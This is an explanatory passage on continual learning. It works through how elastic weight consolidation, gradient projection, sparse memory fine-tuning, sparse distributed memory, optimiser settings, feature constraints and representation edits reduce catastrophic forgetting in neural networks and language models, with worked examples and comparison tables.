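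Rotating both keys by 45 degrees leaves their overlap unchanged but moves the old key to (0.71, 0.71). Both importances are then 0.5, so the penalty resists change equally in every direction. Among the weight changes that fully learn the new answer, the one with the smallest penalty lowers the old output to 0.25, the same as without EWC. A stronger penalty protects the old output only by reducing learning. At λ = 2, the old output is 0.63, but the new one is −0.25 instead of −1.

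The bell curve is also accurate only near the old weights, so the penalty can be too large or too small when the weights change a lot. According to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), the original derivation covers only two tasks, and Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the penalty suits longer sequences of tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC allowed it to learn many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. This test may favour penalties that vary by weight, because strongly shuffled tasks relied on largely different weights in the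 early layers.

Kirkpatrick et al. trained one network on ten Atari games, giving each game a maximum of 1 point for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, helped by a few parameters specific to each game and stored examples of recent play.

Results with large language models are weaker. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on eight tasks in sequence. At the best λ, the model kept an average of 90% of its score on each task, compared with 69% without protection. Making λ a hundred times larger raised the average kept to 99%, but the model's average score on a task right after learning it fell from 0.58 to 0.41.

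Sequential training may itself cause some of the conflict between tasks by increasing the overlap in the weights they depend on. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on summarisation and code completion. The most important weights for the two tasks overlapped little when a separate copy was trained on each, but more when one copy was trained on both in sequence.

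### Keeping updates out of old directions

Gradient projection protects directions instead of individual weights, so rotating the keys makes no difference. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that one example's gradient in a layer is the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. A weight change that is orthogonal to every old input leaves the layer's response to those inputs unchanged. Their method has four steps:

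1. After each task, pass a sample of its training examples through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the squared length of these inputs, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
3. During the next task, replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, which removes the part along the stored directions.
4. After that task, add any important directions that M does not yet contain.

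In the two-key memory with an overlap of 0.5, projection removes the part of q₂'s update that lies along q₁, leaving q₂ − 0.5q₁. Changing the weights along this remainder corrects the output for q₂, while q₁ still returns exactly v₁. The memory can store more pairs this way as long as the keys are linearly independent.

That is also the limit of the pseudo-inverse rule. A layer with N inputs has only N independent directions, and after t random keys, just 1 − t/N of a new key's squared length lies in unused ones. The weight change that corrects an error of a given size must then be longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − t/N). For a layer with 1,000 inputs:

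| Keys already stored | Free share of a new key | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 900 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 990 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no change possible |

Larger weight changes amplify any damage to later cues. Projection prevents overwriting, but the layer eventually runs out of room. This is a form of overload in which the old patterns remain intact but the network can't learn new ones.

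A whole task usually takes up many directions. If each task needs 50 new ones, a layer with 1,000 inputs has none left after 20 tasks. Storing fewer directions per task leaves more for later tasks, but lets new learning change the layer's response to the weaker parts of the old inputs. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020), which assigns each task its own directions in advance, assumes a network large enough to hold every task independently.

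Tasks with similar inputs use up directions more slowly, but the network cannot change its response along a direction they share, even when the new task needs a different answer there. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially, and that projection also prevents new learning from improving performance on old tasks.

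### How often sparse updates collide

Giving every task its own weights would prevent overwriting, but storage would grow with each task and the network would need a way to select which weights to use. A compromise is to share a large pool of memory slots and have each new item change only a few of them.

Suppose each item changes s of S slots, chosen at random. A given slot escapes one later item with probability 1 − s/S, so the share of an old item's slots that M later items change is

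1 − (1 − s/S)^M

A Bloom filter fills according to the same formula. With a million slots and 500 changes per item, the share of slots changed after 1,000 later items is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. The share reaches half after about 1,400 items.

Correlated items collide much sooner. Suppose that half of each item's 500 slots come from a popular group of 10,000, because the items share a topic or a style, and the rest come from the other 990,000:

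| Later items | Slots changed, random | Slots changed, correlated | Changes per slot, random | Changes per slot, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 47% | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 61% | 0.5 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 92% | 86% | 2.5 | 63 |

The correlated items eventually leave slightly more slots unchanged because they use the unpopular slots less often. But by then the popular half of an old item's slots has changed more than a hundred times.

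Changing a slot does not necessarily erase what it stored, because each slot holds a list of numbers and one training step may move them only slightly. The formula measures the opportunity for interference, not the damage, which depends on the size and direction of the changes.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

The worked example matches an experiment in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025). The language model had 1.3 billion parameters, with one ordinary layer replaced by a table of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots whose keys best match its current state and combines their values. It learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, and each training step changed at most 500 slots and no other weights.

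The method chooses slots that the new fact uses often but general text uses rarely. A slot's score is its share of the current lookups, multiplied by

ln((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, the multiplier is 0 for a slot that all of them use and 6.9 for a slot that none use. Search engines use the same kind of score, called TF-IDF, to find the distinctive words in a document.

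After the model learned the new facts, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 11%. The drop was 89% when training changed all the weights of a standard model and 71% with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the model with the memory table started with a higher score and each method used the optimiser that suited it best. Lin and colleagues report that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same optimiser.

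Avoiding the slots needed for general text seems to matter as much as changing few slots. The model forgot more when training updated every slot that a batch used, or the most-used slots without regard to general text. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages and changed up to 10,000 slots for each. Choosing slots at random at that rate would have changed practically every slot, about 18 times on average, yet the model forgot much less than the models trained with the other two methods.

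Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory tables to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They discarded three of its original layers, so they first trained the new tables on general conversations to restore its abilities. The model then learned 1,000 TriviaQA examples quickly with sparse updates. With full fine-tuning, it learned less in the same time and its error rose on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

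They also tried a new score based on KL divergence, which favours slots that the current batch uses unexpectedly often. When the model was trained on TriviaQA, this score preserved its performance on NaturalQuestions slightly less well than TF-IDF did, but it made learning more stable on SimpleQA, another set of questions.

### Sparse distributed memory as a continual learner

Hidden units can also act as storage slots. In the sparse distributed memory that Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988, each unit has an address, and storing a pattern adds its value to every unit whose address is close to the pattern's key. To recall a pattern, the memory sums the values in the units whose addresses are close to the cue. The more similar two keys are, the more units they share.

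Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, built a trainable version with one hidden layer, in which only the k most active units respond to an input. It learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 pictures two at a time, then had to choose among all ten without being told which pair a picture came from. A separate pretrained network had already converted the pictures into lists of 256 numbers. With 10,000 hidden units, the final accuracies were:

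| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21% |
| EWC | 65% |
| Sparse distributed memory, k = 10 | 71% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| Sparse distributed memory with EWC | 86% |
| All classes trained together | 93% |

An accuracy of about 20% means the network recognises only the last two classes it learned. The FlyModel, based on the fruit fly's smell circuit, uses fixed random input weights. Combining the sparse memory with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) worked best, probably because the sparse memory limits which units learn and EWC limits which of their weights can change.

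The slot formula shows that sparse activity alone is not enough to protect earlier learning. Each pair of classes has 10,000 training pictures. If each picture activated 10 of the 10,000 units at random, learning one pair would affect almost every unit. The protection depends on similar pictures activating the same units, so that each task affects only a small part of the network.

The method also depends on preventing the same few units from responding every time. Bricken and colleagues gave every unit's weights the same total length and removed the constant terms that can make some units more active regardless of the input. In a network of 1,000 units, leaving out either measure cut accuracy from 63% to 20%, because the same few units then responded in every task. The method needs fixed inputs as well. When they trained the sparse layer jointly with the network that processed the pictures,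 many units stopped responding and the network forgot again.

### Forgetting in the outputs of absent tokens

Using the Adam optimiser in the same experiment cut accuracy to 23%. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so it continued to change units that were no longer active. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) reports a related problem in language models, affecting weights that seem hardly used for the new data.

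A language model has an output embedding for every token, a vector whose inner product with the model's internal state gives that token's score. At every position in the training text, learning raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. It therefore slightly lowers the score of a token that never appears in the new text at every position. The resulting changes to that token's embedding point in similar directions and nothing opposes them, so they accumulate.

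Adam makes them much larger. Its step for each weight is approximately

η·m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is the average gradient, √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient, m and √v have the same size and nearly cancel. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady gradient of only 10⁻⁷ still moves at 91% of the full rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.1%, while a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁴ keeps half of its step.

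Han and colleagues first located the forgetting by freezing one group of weights at a time while models learned Korean text. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the corresponding input weights had almost no effect, because an input embedding changes only when its token appears.

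Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and on average did not reduce learning. An eighth model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its best learning rate and benefited only at lower ones. In one of the seven settings, two of six runs with different random seeds showed little benefit and poorer learning.

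The size of the problem depends on which tokens the new data lack. For the 410-million-parameter model, Han and colleagues measured how often the correct token in old kinds of text was rare in the new data. This share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% when they were code and 63% when they were Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error). When models instead learned to follow English instructions, most of the forgetting occurred on other tokens, and raising ε removed only 6% to 15% of it.

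The correction must happen during training. Editing the output embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss. Han and colleagues found that the same embeddings hold adjustments that compensate for the drift, so a later edit either erases these adjustments or leaves no drift for them to offset. Raising ε also worked well with replay. On one model, replay alone removed 28% of the forgetting, the higher ε alone removed 70%, and the two together removed 80%.

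### Constraining features instead of weights

A single weight in a language model usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one task can obstruct another. Ning and colleagues found that EWC-style protection for one task constrained another task's features 91% to 96% as much as it constrained the protected task's own features.

Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's features correspond to a recognisable concept. Protecting features reduced the same ratio to between 43% and 61%.

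For each new task, the method identifies the features the task uses. A first penalty discourages changes to other features beyond a small allowance, and a second applies if the task's own features change too little. In a test with one run per setting, the average final score was 0.35 with neither penalty, 0.48 with only the first, 0.39 with only the second and 0.54 with both.

This version stores only a 197-kilobyte list of feature scores per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. Another version stores the model's internal activity on 200 old examples per task and keeps the features stable on those inputs, which makes it partly a form of replay. Both versions need a good sparse autoencoder. The public autoencoders for one of the two models captured only about 57% of the variation in its activity, so Ning and colleagues had to train their own.

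### Editing representations while the weights stay frozen

Another option is to freeze all the original weights and learn a small edit to the model's internal activity. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that change each activity vector only within a few learned directions. The model cannot lose its original knowledge because its weights are frozen, but tasks that share an edit can still overwrite each other's changes to it.

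When a 1-billion-parameter model learned eight tasks with one shared edit, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 33 points. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities reduced the drop to 13 points. CRAFT reduced it to 2.4 points by sharing an edit only among tasks that affect the outputs in similar ways, giving each task a small private edit, and limiting how much a new task can change a shared edit.

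By sharing edits between tasks, CRAFT stored 6.4 million parameters after 15 tasks, compared with 15.7 million for a separate edit per task. It also keeps some old prompts, which it uses to decide which tasks belong together and to train a classifier that recognises the current task. Without task labels, the classifier identified all eight tasks correctly, but it was given several prompts from the same task each time. Identifying the task would be harder if it changed from one prompt to the next.

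### Comparing the methods

Ning and colleagues compared several of these approaches by training Gemma-2 9B on the same eight tasks with each. In the table, learning is the average score on a task right after training on it, and retention is the average share of that score remaining at the end of training. O-LoRA, which is related to gradient projection, gives each task a new low-rank addition whose directions are orthogonal to those of earlier additions.

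| Method | Retention | Learning | Final score | Stored per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.38 | nothing |
| EWC | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 6.5 GB |
| Feature constraints, no old data | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 197 KB |
| Feature constraints, stored activity | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.4 GB |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 500 examples |
| O-LoRA | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 GB |

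EWC and feature constraints without old data differ in final score by no more than the variation between runs, so the clearer advantage of the feature method is that it needs much less storage.

The ranking changed on ten biomedical tasks. Feature constraints with stored activity scored 0.62 and O-LoRA scored 0.51, while EWC scored 0.48, the same as no protection. O-LoRA retained more than most methods but was the worst at learning new tasks. This may be because related tasks need to change the weights in the same directions, which an orthogonality rule discourages, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

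Hossen and colleagues compared methods on the first eight tasks with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. CRAFT's final score was 39.5 out of 100, compared with 32.9 for O-LoRA and 32.0 for EWC. O-LoRA had a large lead over EWC on Gemma but almost none here, so neither comparison gives a ranking that holds for all models.

EWC, gradient projection, feature constraints and CRAFT require knowing during training when one task ends and the next begins. Sparse memory fine-tuning and sparse distributed memory do not, so they suit a continuous stream of data. Lin and colleagues compared sparse memory fine-tuning only with full fine-tuning and LoRA, so its low forgetting cannot be ranked against that of the methods in the table.
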